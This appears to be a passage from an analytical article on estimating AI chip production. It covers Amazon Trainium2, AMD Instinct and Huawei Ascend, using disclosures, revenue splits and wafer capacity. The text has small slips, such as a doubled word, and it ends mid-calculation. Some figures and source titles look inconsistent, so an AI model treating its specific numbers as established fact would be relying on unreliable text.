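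Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, and Broadcom reports revenue but no chip count. Broadcom said on its September call that XPU shipments had risen more than 3.5 times in a year, but "shipments" almost certainly refers to revenue. AI revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was $5.2 billion, according to Converge Digest (2025), and AllMind AI puts XPUs' share at 65 percent, or $3.4 billion. The increase from $3.4 billion to $12.2 billion is 3.6 times, which closely matches Broadcom's figure. If the average price doubled over the year, the number of chips rose only 1.8 times.

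## Amazon's Trainium2: an estimate tested by a company count

Unlike Google, Amazon has published a count for one of its accelerators, Trainium2. The chip launched in late 2024 and has about two-thirds of the H100's peak speed. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs it. Amazon installs it in the data centers of its cloud division, AWS, and rents out the computing time. The main customer is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

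Amazon rents out Trainium2s instead of selling them, so there is no sales revenue to divide by a price. There is also no supplier like Broadcom whose accounts show most of the spending. Two outside firms, Marvell and Alchip, help with the design, but they reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from the TPU. Epoch AI therefore started from the data centers where the chips are installed.

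Epoch AI released its first estimates on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. It estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2s at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 2 million to 3 million. On 5 February, Amazon (2026) announced that it had "1.4 million chips landed". Epoch AI's estimate was about 1.8 times that count, and even the bottom of its range was more than 40 percent too high. On 23 March, Epoch AI (2026) cut its estimate to about 1.4 million. It counts 1.5 Trainium2s as one H100, so the cut removed about 730,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 5 percent of the world total it had published in January.

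### From two data centers to a total

Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI explained the original calculation in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, written in January 2026. The calculation starts with two campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier, one in New Carlisle, Indiana, and one in Mississippi. Using satellite data and Amazon's statements, Epoch estimated that the two sites had 750,000 Trainium2s in June 2025 and would have 1.3 million by 9 January 2026. New Carlisle accounted for 1 million of the 1.3 million, in line with Amazon's target for the end of 2025. Nobody had confirmed that all the chips were running, but chips arrive before they are installed, so it seemed safe to assume that Amazon at least had them.

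The calculation then needs the two sites' share of all Trainium2s. Amazon had said that revenue from renting out Trainium2 grew 150 percent in the third quarter of 2025, just after the sites began operating. If revenue per chip stayed the same, 60 percent of that quarter's revenue came from newly added chips. SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user and needed far more chips than Amazon did for its own services. On the other hand, Anthropic already had Trainium capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI settled on a share of about half:

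1.3 million ÷ 0.52 = 2.5 million

After Amazon's announcement, Epoch AI published a more explicit version of the method, which splits the share in two:

*total = chips at the two sites ÷ (the sites' share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all chips)*

| Quantity | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at New Carlisle, end of 2025 | 714,000 | 500,000 to 1 million |
| Chips in Mississippi, end of 2025 | 320,000 | 190,000 to 540,000 |
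| The sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s | not given | 70% to 85% |
| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s | not given | 60% to 90% |
| Resulting total | 1.9 million | 1.3 million to 2.7 million |

The range for New Carlisle runs from the nearly 500,000 chips that Amazon confirmed in October to the million it planned for the end of the year. The range for Mississippi is based on Epoch AI's general error estimate for data centers, since it thinks its figures are within a factor of 1.5 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The 85 percent comes from a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, mostly from before these two sites, was about 15 percent of its year-end capacity. The weakest input is Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s, which Epoch AI calls a rough guess.

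The next table keeps the number of chips at the two sites at 1.034 million and changes only the shares.

| The sites' share of Anthropic's chips | Anthropic has 60% of all chips | Anthropic has 75% | Anthropic has 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.46 million | 1.97 million | 1.64 million |
| 77.5% | 2.22 million | 1.78 million | 1.48 million |
| 85% | 2.03 million | 1.62 million | 1.35 million |

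So even a perfect count of the chips at the two sites would leave the total uncertain by a factor of 1.8. An error in the sites' combined share matters more when that share is small. With a million chips at the sites, lowering the share from 90 to 80 percent adds about 140,000 chips to the estimated total, while lowering it from 60 to 50 percent adds 333,000.

The site counts are uncertain too. If every range in the model is log-normal (symmetrical when measured as a ratio), the two sites together had 780,000 to 1.4 million chips. Dividing by the shares to estimate the total gives 1.3 million to 2.7 million, which is more than twice as wide. Much of the extra width comes from scaling up a partial count, since the ratio of the top of the range to the bottom rises only from 1.8 to 2.1.

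Amazon's count is near the bottom of the later model's range. This is weak evidence of the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI already knew the count when it published the model. The number of chips at the sites is more useful as a lower limit. Epoch AI describes large Trainium data centers as a "robust floor" on the total, but says it has less confidence in its Trainium estimates than in those for any other designer's chips.

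### Which input was wrong

If the later figure of 1.034 million chips is correct, both inputs to the January estimate were wrong. The two sites had 74 percent of Amazon's 1.4 million chips, not the 52 percent assumed in the estimate, which alone would have made it 42 percent too high. The January site count of 1.3 million was also 26 percent above the later figure, although it was for a date nine days after the end of the year. Multiplied together, the two errors account for the factor of 1.8.

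The count of 1.3 million is also hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's figure. If the two sites had 1.3 million chips and these were 85 percent of Anthropic's Trainium2s, Anthropic alone would have had 1.53 million, more than Amazon's count for all users.

Even 1.034 million may be too high. When Amazon announced the 1.4 million total, it described Project Rainier as having "500,000+" Trainium2s. That figure may have covered only New Carlisle, or dated from the previous autumn. But if the two sites together had only about 500,000, their share was 36 percent and the January site count was 2.6 times too high. The assumed share would also have been too high, which partly offset the error.

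The revised delivery dates raise the same doubt. Epoch AI spreads the total over time using SemiAnalysis's estimates of how fast production grew.

| Trainium2s delivered | January estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| First half of 2025 | 850,000 | 450,000 |
| Second half of 2025 | 1.15 million | 650,000 |
| Total | 2.5 million | 1.4 million |

The revised estimates give 750,000 chips delivered by the middle of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites already had exactly that many, which would leave none for Anthropic's earlier capacity or Amazon's own services. Either Amazon received more of its chips early or the sites had fewer than 750,000, and an outside analyst can't tell which from the total alone.

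### What "landed" leaves open

Using Amazon's count as a figure for the end of 2025 requires some interpretation, because "landed" could mean delivered or operating. Converge Digest's *Amazon Q4 highlights accelerating AWS infrastructure spending* reported the chips as "deployed", which is more specific than Amazon's wording. Epoch AI notes that Amazon also called Trainium2 "fully subscribed", meaning that customers had taken all of it, which suggests the chips were operating. Epoch AI's estimates aim to count delivered chips.

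The date is also uncertain. The statement was not part of the quarterly accounts, so it probably gives the total on 5 February rather than 31 December. At the revised pace for the second half of 2025, Amazon would have received about 127,000 Trainium2s in those 36 days. If "landed" means delivered, the total at the end of the year was closer to 1.27 million. If it means operating, chips awaiting installation must also be counted, and with an installation time of about five weeks they would offset the 127,000 subtracted. Epoch AI keeps 1.4 million as its central estimate and suggests an error of perhaps 10 percent either way.

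On the earnings call, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said "over 1.4 million", according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. He would probably have said 1.5 million if Amazon had reached that many chips, so the actual count was most likely less than 100,000 above 1.4 million. "Over" can cover a much larger gap when the number is rounder. In February, Amazon also said that its data center chips had an annual revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of over $10 billion, its first disclosure of revenue for them, according to GeekWire's *AWS growth hits 3 year high*. On its next call, Amazon put the run rate at over $20 billion after growth of nearly 40 percent in one quarter, so the earlier figure must have been at least $14 billion unless the definition changed.

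None of this reconciles the January estimate with Amazon's count. Adding 10 percent to the count gives 1.54 million, and the estimate of 2.5 million is still 62 percent higher.

Amazon's count also leaves out its older chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia, and estimates for those are much further apart. The research firm Omdia estimated that 1.3 million Amazon AI chips of all types were deployed in 2024. Subtracting 300,000 Trainium2s leaves about 1 million older chips, whereas SemiAnalysis's production data suggest only about 200,000. The difference matters less for computing power, because each older chip has about 30 percent of a Trainium2's speed, so a million of them would be equivalent to about 300,000 Trainium2s.

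### The forecast from wafers

In February 2025 Morgan Stanley used TSMC's CoWoS allocations to forecast production of 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. Epoch AI now estimates 300,000 for 2024, which it gets by taking about a fifth of Amazon's total of 1.4 million. The two estimates add up to Amazon's total, but the match is partly circular because Epoch AI derived its estimate from that total.

A fairer test uses only what was available before Amazon's announcement. SemiAnalysis estimated that Trainium2 production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024. According to You and colleagues, Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2025 was a range of 1.1 million to 1.4 million:

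1.1 million + (1.1 million ÷ 4) = 1.375 million

1.4 million + (1.4 million ÷ 4) = 1.75 million

The low end of the bank's forecast is within 2 percent of Amazon's count, and the high end is 25 percent above it. Both are much closer to the count than 2.5 million is. Epoch AI had this forecast in January but thought it was too low, because the two sites alone seemed to have 1.3 million chips. It estimated 2 million Trainium2s for 2025, 43 percent above the top of the bank's range.

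The forecast may have been more than lucky, because it didn't require a guess about Anthropic's share of the chips and TSMC's capacity seems to limit Amazon's output. Jassy has said that makers of advanced chips depend on the same supplier, which gives each a limited allocation every year (Infobae, *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial*, 2026). If demand exceeds the allocation, the number of wafers should be a good guide to the number of chips.

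Timing explains little of the match between the estimate and Amazon's count. With Epoch AI's eight-week packaging lag, chips delivered by 5 February would mostly have entered packaging by 11 December, so Amazon's count would exclude about 70,000 of the chips packaged in 2025. It would exclude more if "landed" means operating.

Still, Morgan Stanley made the forecast with most of the year to go, and TSMC can move capacity between customers in that time. The forecast also included about 180,000 Trainium3s, the next generation, in 2025. Amazon later said that Trainium3 had "just started shipping at the start of 2026". TSMC could have packaged 180,000 of them before then, so Amazon's statement does not show that the forecast was wrong, but there is no count to confirm it. A good result for one chip is encouraging but does not establish how accurate such forecasts usually are.

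### Trainium3 and chip revenue in 2026

Amazon's later statements are mostly about revenue and demand. In February, Amazon expected customers to commit to nearly all its Trainium3 supply by mid-2026. On the next call, it said Trainium2 had largely sold out, Trainium3 was nearly fully subscribed, and it had over $225 billion in revenue commitments for Trainium. These statements indicate strong demand, but they don't reveal how many chips Amazon has made, because it could sell out a small supply or a large one.

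Amazon's chip business had passed a run rate of $25 billion by July, according to Expansión's *Amazon gastó 66,100 millones de dólares en infraestructura para IA* (2026) and Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out*. Dividing this figure by a chip price wouldn't show how many chips were produced, because it is mostly rent from chips installed over several years. It also includes Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, which already had a run rate of several billion dollars in February.

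Epoch AI models Trainium2 deliveries in 2025 as growing by 11 to 22 percent a quarter. Continuing that pace would add about 380,000 to 440,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, increasing the stock of 1.4 million by 27 to 31 percent. Amazon's chip revenue grew by nearly 40 percent in that quarter. The extra growth could have come from Graviton or from the faster Trainium3, which Epoch AI left out of its model for lack of evidence. The revenue growth is therefore consistent with the estimate, but it would also be consistent with considerably more or fewer chips.

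Amazon also estimated that the chip business would have a run rate of about $50 billion if it sold the chips produced in 2026 to AWS and outside customers. This is closer to the kind of revenue that Nvidia reports, but Amazon gave neither Graviton's share nor a price. If Trainium accounted for $40 billion, that would be 4 million chips at $10,000 each, or 2 million at $20,000. SemiAnalysis estimates that Trainium2 costs about $4,000 to produce, which would imply the lower price at a gross margin of 60 percent. Trainium3 may cost more.

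Amazon plans to start selling Trainium chips to other companies in late 2027 but has not published prices, according to Infobae. It will record revenue from those sales as soon as the chips leave its inventory, whereas a chip in its own cloud earns revenue over five or six years. Amazon's chip revenue could then jump because it is selling more of its chips, even if production has not increased.

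## AMD's Instinct: revenue and wafers shared with server processors

AMD sells its Instinct accelerators, so their revenue appears in its accounts every quarter, but only as part of a data center figure that also covers its EPYC server processors. That figure was $8.55 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *AMD prevé ingresos de 17.000 millones de dólares en el cuarto trimestre* (2026). AMD credited both product lines for the growth in data center revenue but did not say how much each brought in.

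Estimates based on packaging previously avoided this problem, because AMD's CoWoS wafers apparently went almost entirely into accelerators. That is changing because Venice, the newest EPYC processor, also needs CoWoS.

### Splitting the revenue

AMD said that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, and that revenue from the MI300 series, the main Instinct chips at the time, exceeded $1 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI estimated the other quarters from these figures by assuming that Instinct's share rose steadily through the year. For 2025, it had no such figures and relied on AMD's comments about demand.

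| Quarter | Data center revenue | Instinct share | Instinct revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | $2.34 billion | 30% | $0.7 billion |
| Q2 2024 | $2.83 billion | 36% | Over $1 billion |
| Q3 2024 | $3.55 billion | 42% | $1.5 billion |
| Q4 2024 | $3.86 billion | 47% | $1.8 billion |
| Q1 2025 | $3.67 billion | 35–45% | $1.3–1.7 billion |
| Q2 2025 | $3.24 billion | 25–40% | $0.8–1.3 billion |

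The 2024 quarters add up to $5 billion, or 40 percent of the year's data center revenue. Epoch AI also lists a share of 44 percent for the full year, which would mean $5.5 billion. AMD's figure of "over $5 billion" is consistent with either, so even in the year with the best information, revenue is uncertain by 10 percent before prices are considered.

Epoch AI puts Instinct's share for the third quarter of 2025 at 35 to 50 percent in one place and 40 to 53 percent in another. In November 2026 AMD said it expected fourth-quarter accelerator revenue to exceed server processor revenue for the first time, according to Multiplayer.it's *I PC costano troppo e la domanda frena*. Instinct's share must therefore have been below half in every earlier quarter, which rules out the top of the second range.

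### A low and a high count for one quarter

Epoch AI takes its Instinct prices mostly from analysts and the press:

| Chip | Price range |
|---|---|
| MI300A | $6,000 to $7,500 |
| MI300X | $10,000 to $15,000 |
| MI325X | $10,000 to $20,000 |
| MI350X | $22,000 to $25,000 |
| MI355X | $25,000 to $30,000 |

The low end of the MI300X price range is what Microsoft reportedly paid. The MI325X has a wide price range because AMD probably gave large customers discounts when demand was weak.

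In the third quarter of 2025, AMD's data center revenue was $4.34 billion, and the new MI350 series (the MI350X and MI355X) probably made up most of Instinct revenue. For a low count, assume that Instinct's share was 35 percent and that every chip was an MI355X at the top price:

$4.34 billion × 35% ÷ $30,000 ≈ 51,000 accelerators

For a high count, assume a share of 50 percent, or $2.17 billion, with 60 percent of that from MI350Xs and 40 percent from MI325Xs, all at the lowest prices:

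$1.30 billion ÷ $22,000 + $0.87 billion ÷ $10,000 ≈ 146,000 accelerators

Both results require every input to be wrong in the same direction, so the true count is probably well between the two. If Instinct's share is 42.5 percent, and three-quarters of its revenue comes from the MI350 series at $25,000 each and the rest from MI325Xs at $15,000, the count is about 86,000. Prices and product mix add more uncertainty than Instinct's share does. Between the low case and the high one, they double the count, while the share raises it by 43 percent.

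The MI300A shows how a cheap product can distort a chip count inferred from revenue. AMD delivered about 44,500 of them for El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, mostly in the middle of 2024. At $6,750 each, they brought in $300 million, or 6 percent of that year's $5 billion in Instinct revenue. If the rest came from MI300Xs at $12,500 each, the MI300As were 11 percent of the chips.

### Estimates for 2026

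AMD reported $6.7 billion of data center revenue for the second quarter of 2026. *AMD postQ* (Sharma, 2026) presents AMD's results alongside analysts' estimates compiled by Visible Alpha. These estimates divide the revenue into $2.8 billion for accelerators and $3.9 billion for server processors, and give 159,000 accelerators at an average price of $18,561. The accelerator estimates are slightly inconsistent, since 159,000 times $18,561 is $2.95 billion, 5 percent more than the $2.8 billion estimate.

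Visible Alpha's estimate of 209 percent year-over-year growth in accelerator revenue implies about $0.9 billion for the second quarter of 2025, which is within Epoch AI's range. The price is harder to reconcile because it is below the entire range for the MI350X. AMD may have given large discounts or still been selling many older chips. At $25,000 each, $2.8 billion would buy only 112,000 accelerators, 30 percent fewer than Visible Alpha's count.

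Server sales give a rough upper limit on Instinct revenue for the third quarter. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports AMD chief executive Lisa Su as saying that server sales to both cloud companies and other businesses had more than doubled in a year. If Instinct's share of data center revenue a year earlier was 35 to 50 percent, servers brought in $2.2 billion to $2.8 billion then and at least $4.3 billion to $5.6 billion in the 2026 quarter. That leaves at most $2.9 billion to $4.2 billion for Instinct.

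### The MI308X: made in one year, sold in another or not at all

The MI308X is a version of the MI300X that AMD designed for China to comply with US export rules. In April 2025 the US government restricted it too, and AMD (2025) recorded about $800 million in inventory and related charges for the second quarter. In August the government was still reviewing AMD's license applications, according to HotHardware's *AMD Posts Record Q2 Earnings Despite Big Hit*. By November AMD had received some licenses, but its third-quarter results included no MI308 revenue from China, according to HotHardware's *AMD Crushes Earnings With Record Revenue On AI Chip And Gaming Demand*. AMD sold some of the chips in the fourth quarter and reversed $360 million of the charge, leaving $440 million.

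No published count of these chips exists, but their number can be roughly estimated from their production cost. If each cost $4,000 to make, a little more than Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia's H200, the full charge would cover 200,000 chips, of which AMD would have sold 90,000 and kept 110,000. The real numbers are lower if the charge included purchase obligations, as Nvidia's charge for its H20s did.

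AMD also estimated the lost sales for the year at $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion. If the $800 million of inventory was meant for those sales, the chips would have earned a gross margin of 47 to 56 percent. AMD's company-wide margin without the charge was about 54 percent, which is within that range, so the inventory and the lost sales plausibly involve the same chips.

Epoch AI assigns the whole batch to late 2024 and early 2025, when AMD probably made it. A count based on sales would put 90,000 of the chips in the fourth quarter of 2025 and omit the rest. To avoid counting those 90,000 twice, Epoch AI removes the fourth-quarter sales from its production count. Nvidia's unsold H20s require the same treatment, except that AMD later sold some of its chips.

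The charge also distorts prices inferred from cost. It cut AMD's adjusted gross margin for the quarter from about 54 percent to 43 percent. An analyst who used the lower margin to turn production cost into a price would underestimate the price by 19 percent and so overestimate the number of chips by 24 percent.

### What the 2025 wafers became

Epoch AI estimates that Instinct used 49,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024 and 55,000 in 2025. JP Morgan's figures for AMD as a whole are 45,000 and 52,000, or 8 and 5 percent lower. This close agreement suggests that other AMD products used little CoWoS in those years. But the two estimates may share sources, and estimates of memory use differ more. TrendForce puts AMD's share of the HBM that chip designers used in 2025 at 10 percent by value, compared with Epoch AI's 7 percent.

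Neither wafer figure shows how many accelerators AMD sold. Epoch AI estimates Instinct revenue for 2025 at about $7.2 billion, a fifth of AMD's total. At an average price of $15,000 to $25,000, AMD would have sold 290,000 to 480,000 accelerators, or only five to nine for each of the 55,000 wafers. Most of the recent Instinct chips carry eight memory stacks, as Nvidia's Blackwell does, so a wafer probably holds a similar number of packages. At Blackwell's 14 to 16 per wafer, 55,000 wafers would produce 770,000 to 880,000 accelerators.

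Unsold chips account for part of the gap. AMD's stock of finished goods doubled in 2025 to about $2.2 billion and reached $2.5 billion by March 2026. This figure also includes processors, so Epoch AI assumes that Instinct made up 40 percent of it, with a range of 15 to 70 percent. At $6,000 each, close to Epoch AI's estimated cost for a B200, 40 percent of the March stock would be about 170,000 accelerators, roughly as many as Visible Alpha estimates AMD sold in the second quarter of 2026. The MI308Xs packaged in early 2025 would add to that, as would chips packaged late that year for sale in 2026. Any remaining difference probably comes from the assumed prices or package size.

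### Processors in the wafer forecast

Digital Citizen reports a forecast that AMD's demand for CoWoS will rise from 130,000 wafers in 2026 to 530,000 in 2027, and gives the share for Venice, AMD's server processor. Subtracting that share leaves the wafers available for accelerators.

| | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AMD | 130,000 wafers | 530,000 wafers | 4.1 times |
| Venice | 50,000 wafers | 270,000 wafers | 5.4 times |
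| Everything else | 80,000 wafers | 260,000 wafers | 3.3 times |
| Venice processors | 1.25 million | 6.75 million | 5.4 times |

Processors would therefore take more than half of AMD's wafers in 2027, so counting all 530,000 as accelerator wafers would double the estimate of accelerators produced. Digital Citizen doesn't name the forecaster, but it may be Morgan Stanley, whose forecast Yang reports.

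The forecast has exactly 25 Venice processors per wafer in both years, so the forecaster probably started from processor shipments and divided by 25. The number of accelerator wafers then depends on that ratio. At 20 processors per wafer, 6.75 million Venices need 337,500 wafers, leaving 192,500 for everything else. At 30 per wafer, they need 225,000, leaving 305,000.

The number of accelerators should grow more slowly than their wafers, because the new MI455X uses more packaging per chip than earlier models. To take invented ratios, ten accelerators per wafer in 2026 and seven in 2027 would give:

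80,000 × 10 = 800,000

260,000 × 7 = 1.82 million

The number of accelerators would then grow only 2.3 times, although their wafers grew 3.3 times and AMD's total 4.1 times.

AMD's revenue can't give a better estimate of how the wafers are split. By Visible Alpha's estimate, server processors brought in 58 percent of data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026, before AMD had recorded any revenue from Venice. They also bring in much less per wafer. At the average server processor price of $1,547, 25 processors bring in about $39,000, while seven accelerators at $30,000 bring in $210,000. Venice will probably cost more than the average processor, but it would need to cost more than five times as much to match the accelerators' revenue per wafer.

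### Revenue and gigawatts for the MI400 series

The MI455X is part of the MI400 series, AMD's newest accelerators, and started shipping in volume in the third quarter of 2026. AMD sells it for use in Helios, a rack that also contains Venice processors and networking. AMD has given figures for the series in revenue and gigawatts, but its earnings releases don't include a unit count.

AMD expects data center revenue to grow by about 50 percent in the fourth quarter, to roughly $12.8 billion. If accelerators bring in more than half of that, their revenue will be more than $6.4 billion. Estimating unit sales from this figure is unreliable because the MI455X has no well-documented price. $6.4 billion would buy about 213,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, or 128,000 at $50,000.

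Customer warrants (rights to buy AMD shares) also complicate estimates of chip numbers from revenue. Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026) reports that their effect on the accounts came up on AMD's November call. US accounting rules generally require a company to subtract the value of such warrants from revenue, so dividing the reduced revenue by the nominal price per chip would give too few chips. Counting revenue from other parts of a Helios rack as accelerator revenue would give too many.

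Deals measured in gigawatts are plans for electrical capacity. According to AllMind AI's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, OpenAI agreed to take six gigawatts of the MI450 series over several years. That series is the part of the MI400 line that includes the MI455X. Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3* reports that deployment of the first gigawatt was due to start in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's agreement is for up to two gigawatts. Kovar mentions roughly three gigawatts of AMD deployments planned for 2027, but the number comes from his account of an analyst's question, not from an AMD forecast.

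If each accelerator needs two to three kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, three gigawatts would supply 1 million to 1.5 million accelerators. AMD's revenue forecast offers a rough check:

- AMD's reported revenue and its fourth-quarter forecast total about $52 billion for 2026. Su expects growth of more than 80 percent in 2027, which means at least $94 billion.
- AMD expects the data center segment to exceed 80 percent of that, or about $75 billion.
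- Su also expects server revenue to double. If it is $18 billion in 2026, which would fit the estimates for the second and third quarters, it will reach $36 billion and leave about $39 billion for accelerators.

If AMD sells 1 million to 1.5 million accelerators for $39 billion, the average price is $26,000 to $39,000, which is believable for the successor to the MI355X. At the 1.82 million from the wafer example, the average falls to $21,000, less than AMD charges for an MI350X. Either AMD gets fewer than seven accelerators per wafer, or it will use some of those wafers for chips it sells in 2028.

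## Huawei's Ascend: production estimates for a company that discloses little

Huawei is China's largest designer of AI accelerators, which it sells under the name Ascend. It publishes nothing comparable to Nvidia's quarterly revenue or Amazon's unit count, so public estimates of its production come from officials, analysts and people who claim to know the company's plans. For 2025, these estimates range from 200,000 to 812,000 accelerators.

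The two main models that year were the 910B, which has one logic die, and the 910C, which has two of the same dies in one package. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract manufacturer, makes these dies on a 7 nm-class process. Huawei also has a large stock of dies made by TSMC, and much of the disagreement is about how to treat them.

### What the 2025 figures count

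The lowest figure comes from the US Commerce Department. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House hearing that Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. It is unclear from his statement whether this capacity forecast includes chips built from foreign parts. Epoch AI suggests that it may cover only chips made entirely within China.

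Bloomberg's figures come from people familiar with Huawei's plans. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, the Bloomberg article carried by Gulf News, reports that Huawei told customers it could sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of 2025 and had reserved about 100,000 more, mainly for its own cloud division. The often-repeated figure of 300,000 is therefore a plan for one model. The same people put the whole Ascend line at up to 1 million dies, including dies already in stock. The 910Cs would use 600,000 dies, leaving enough for 400,000 910Bs.

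The bank Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each model, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher total of 805,000 Ascends, including 653,000 of the newer 910C, and explicitly counts dies from both TSMC and SMIC. The research firm IDC later put Huawei's 2025 shipments in China at about 812,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026).

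| Origin of the figure | 910B | 910C | All Ascends | Logic dies needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Not given | Not given | Up to 200,000 | 200,000 to 400,000 |
| Bloomberg | Up to 400,000 (inferred) | 300,000 | Up to 700,000 (inferred) | Up to 1 million |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1.05 million |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1.46 million |
| IDC | Not given | Not given | 812,000 | Unknown |

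Bloomberg's and Bernstein's estimates agree almost exactly when Bloomberg's die count is converted to packages. SemiAnalysis's estimate is only 15 percent higher than Bernstein's in packages but 39 percent higher in dies, because it includes many more 910Cs, which have two dies each. The choice of estimate therefore affects total computing power more than the number of chips.

Epoch AI estimates about 600,000 910Cs and 200,000 910Bs. It prefers SemiAnalysis's figures because they are detailed and SemiAnalysis knows the industry, while the other estimates reached the public only as numbers in press reports. IDC's total supports that choice because it is within 1 percent of a forecast SemiAnalysis published in September 2025, though IDC also relied on its own research rather than a count from Huawei.

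### From SMIC's wafers to a number of Ascends

A supply-based estimate for Huawei starts with logic wafers instead of packaging, so the first input is SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below. Patel and colleagues give 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, which they call conservative, while SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gives nearly 50,000. These figures are close, but Ascend's share of that capacity is far less certain because SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors and other companies' accelerators on the same lines.

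Patel and colleagues think Ascend gets a fairly small share. They write that a single-digit percentage would be enough for more than a million dies, and that "millions" of dies would take at most 20,000 wafers a month. They give those millions as a monthly figure but presumably mean a yearly one, because 20,000 wafers hold only about 1.5 million whole dies of this size.

Die size is better known. Epoch AI puts each of the 910C's two dies at about 665 mm². At that size, a wafer holds about 76 whole dies, by the same approximation used earlier for an 800 mm² die.

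SMIC doesn't publish its yield, so the low case has to rely on a hypothetical calculation. Epoch AI supposes that 70 percent of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work and calculates that, at the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800 mm² dies would. For a 665 mm² die, the yield would be 18 percent. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis used a similar 20 percent as a pessimistic case in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*. For the high case, 50 percent is a reasonable ceiling because it is the bottom of the range that Epoch AI uses for advanced processes in general, and SemiAnalysis assumes that SMIC's yields are below TSMC's.

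| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC wafers a month for Ascend | 2,250 (5% of 45,000) | 20,000 |
| Whole dies per wafer | 76 | 76 |
| Die yield | 18% | 50% |
| Packaging yield | 80% | 80% |

The packaging yield is Epoch AI's assumption for Ascend. If every die went into a 910C, at two dies each, the results for a year would be:

2,250 × 12 × 76 × 0.18 ÷ 2 × 0.8 ≈ 148,000 accelerators

20,000 × 12 × 76 × 0.50 ÷ 2 × 0.8 ≈ 3.6 million accelerators

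The high count is about 25 times the low one. Uncertainty about Ascend's share of the wafers accounts for a factor of nine and uncertainty about yield for less than three, so even an exact yield figure from inside SMIC would leave about a ninefold range.

Every published figure for 2025 fits inside this range. To make 200,000 910Cs at the low yield, SMIC would need to give Ascend about 3,000 wafers a month, or 7 percent of its capacity, so the Commerce Department's number is plausible for chips with Chinese dies. A much higher number is also plausible. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. That would take 12 percent of capacity at a yield of 50 percent, or 34 percent at 18 percent.

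None of this includes the factories Huawei is building for itself. Patel and colleagues cite reports that these factories' combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026.

### Dies and memory bought abroad

Huawei could ship more than SMIC's output allowed because it had stockpiled both of the main parts of an Ascend.

The first stock is logic dies from TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of them in violation of US export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers in 2024 through another Chinese company, Sophgo. At 76 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies need at least 38,000 wafers, so $500 million is at most $13,100 per wafer, and less if some dies failed. The two estimates are compatible, because that price is believable for a process two generations older than the 3 nm process, whose wafers Epoch AI prices at $20,000.

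Reports convert this stock of dies into different mixes of chips. SemiAnalysis writes that it is enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which together use 2.9 million dies. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives 1.4 million to 1.5 million 910Cs if all the dies go into that model. Adding 800,000 910Bs to 1.5 million 910Cs would therefore count 800,000 dies twice.

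Huawei's stock of TSMC dies is large enough that Ascend shipments tell us almost nothing about SMIC's output. The shipments SemiAnalysis counted for 2024 and 2025 together required about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of packages failed, and TSMC's dies alone could have been enough. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC dies in the 910C, along with memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. The figures of 805,000 shipped and 200,000 from a purely Chinese supply chain could therefore both be right.

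The second stock is HBM. On 2 December 2024 the US government announced controls on exporting advanced HBM to China, with full compliance required by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million stacks to China, 7 million of them between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers and routes bring the estimated total to 13 million. Chinese buyers had time to prepare because the rules had been expected for months.

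A 910B uses four 16 GB stacks and a 910C uses eight, so both models need four stacks per logic die. The 2.9 million TSMC dies would therefore use 11.6 million stacks, or 89 percent of the imported memory. If Huawei got only 80 percent of that memory, as Epoch AI assumes, it had enough for 2.6 million dies, fewer than TSMC had already supplied. In that case, every die from SMIC needed memory that Huawei didn't have in stock.

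How much memory was left at the end of 2025 is harder to estimate, because the answer is a small difference between two large numbers. Epoch AI gives Huawei 10.4 million stacks and subtracts what it needed for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs since late 2024:

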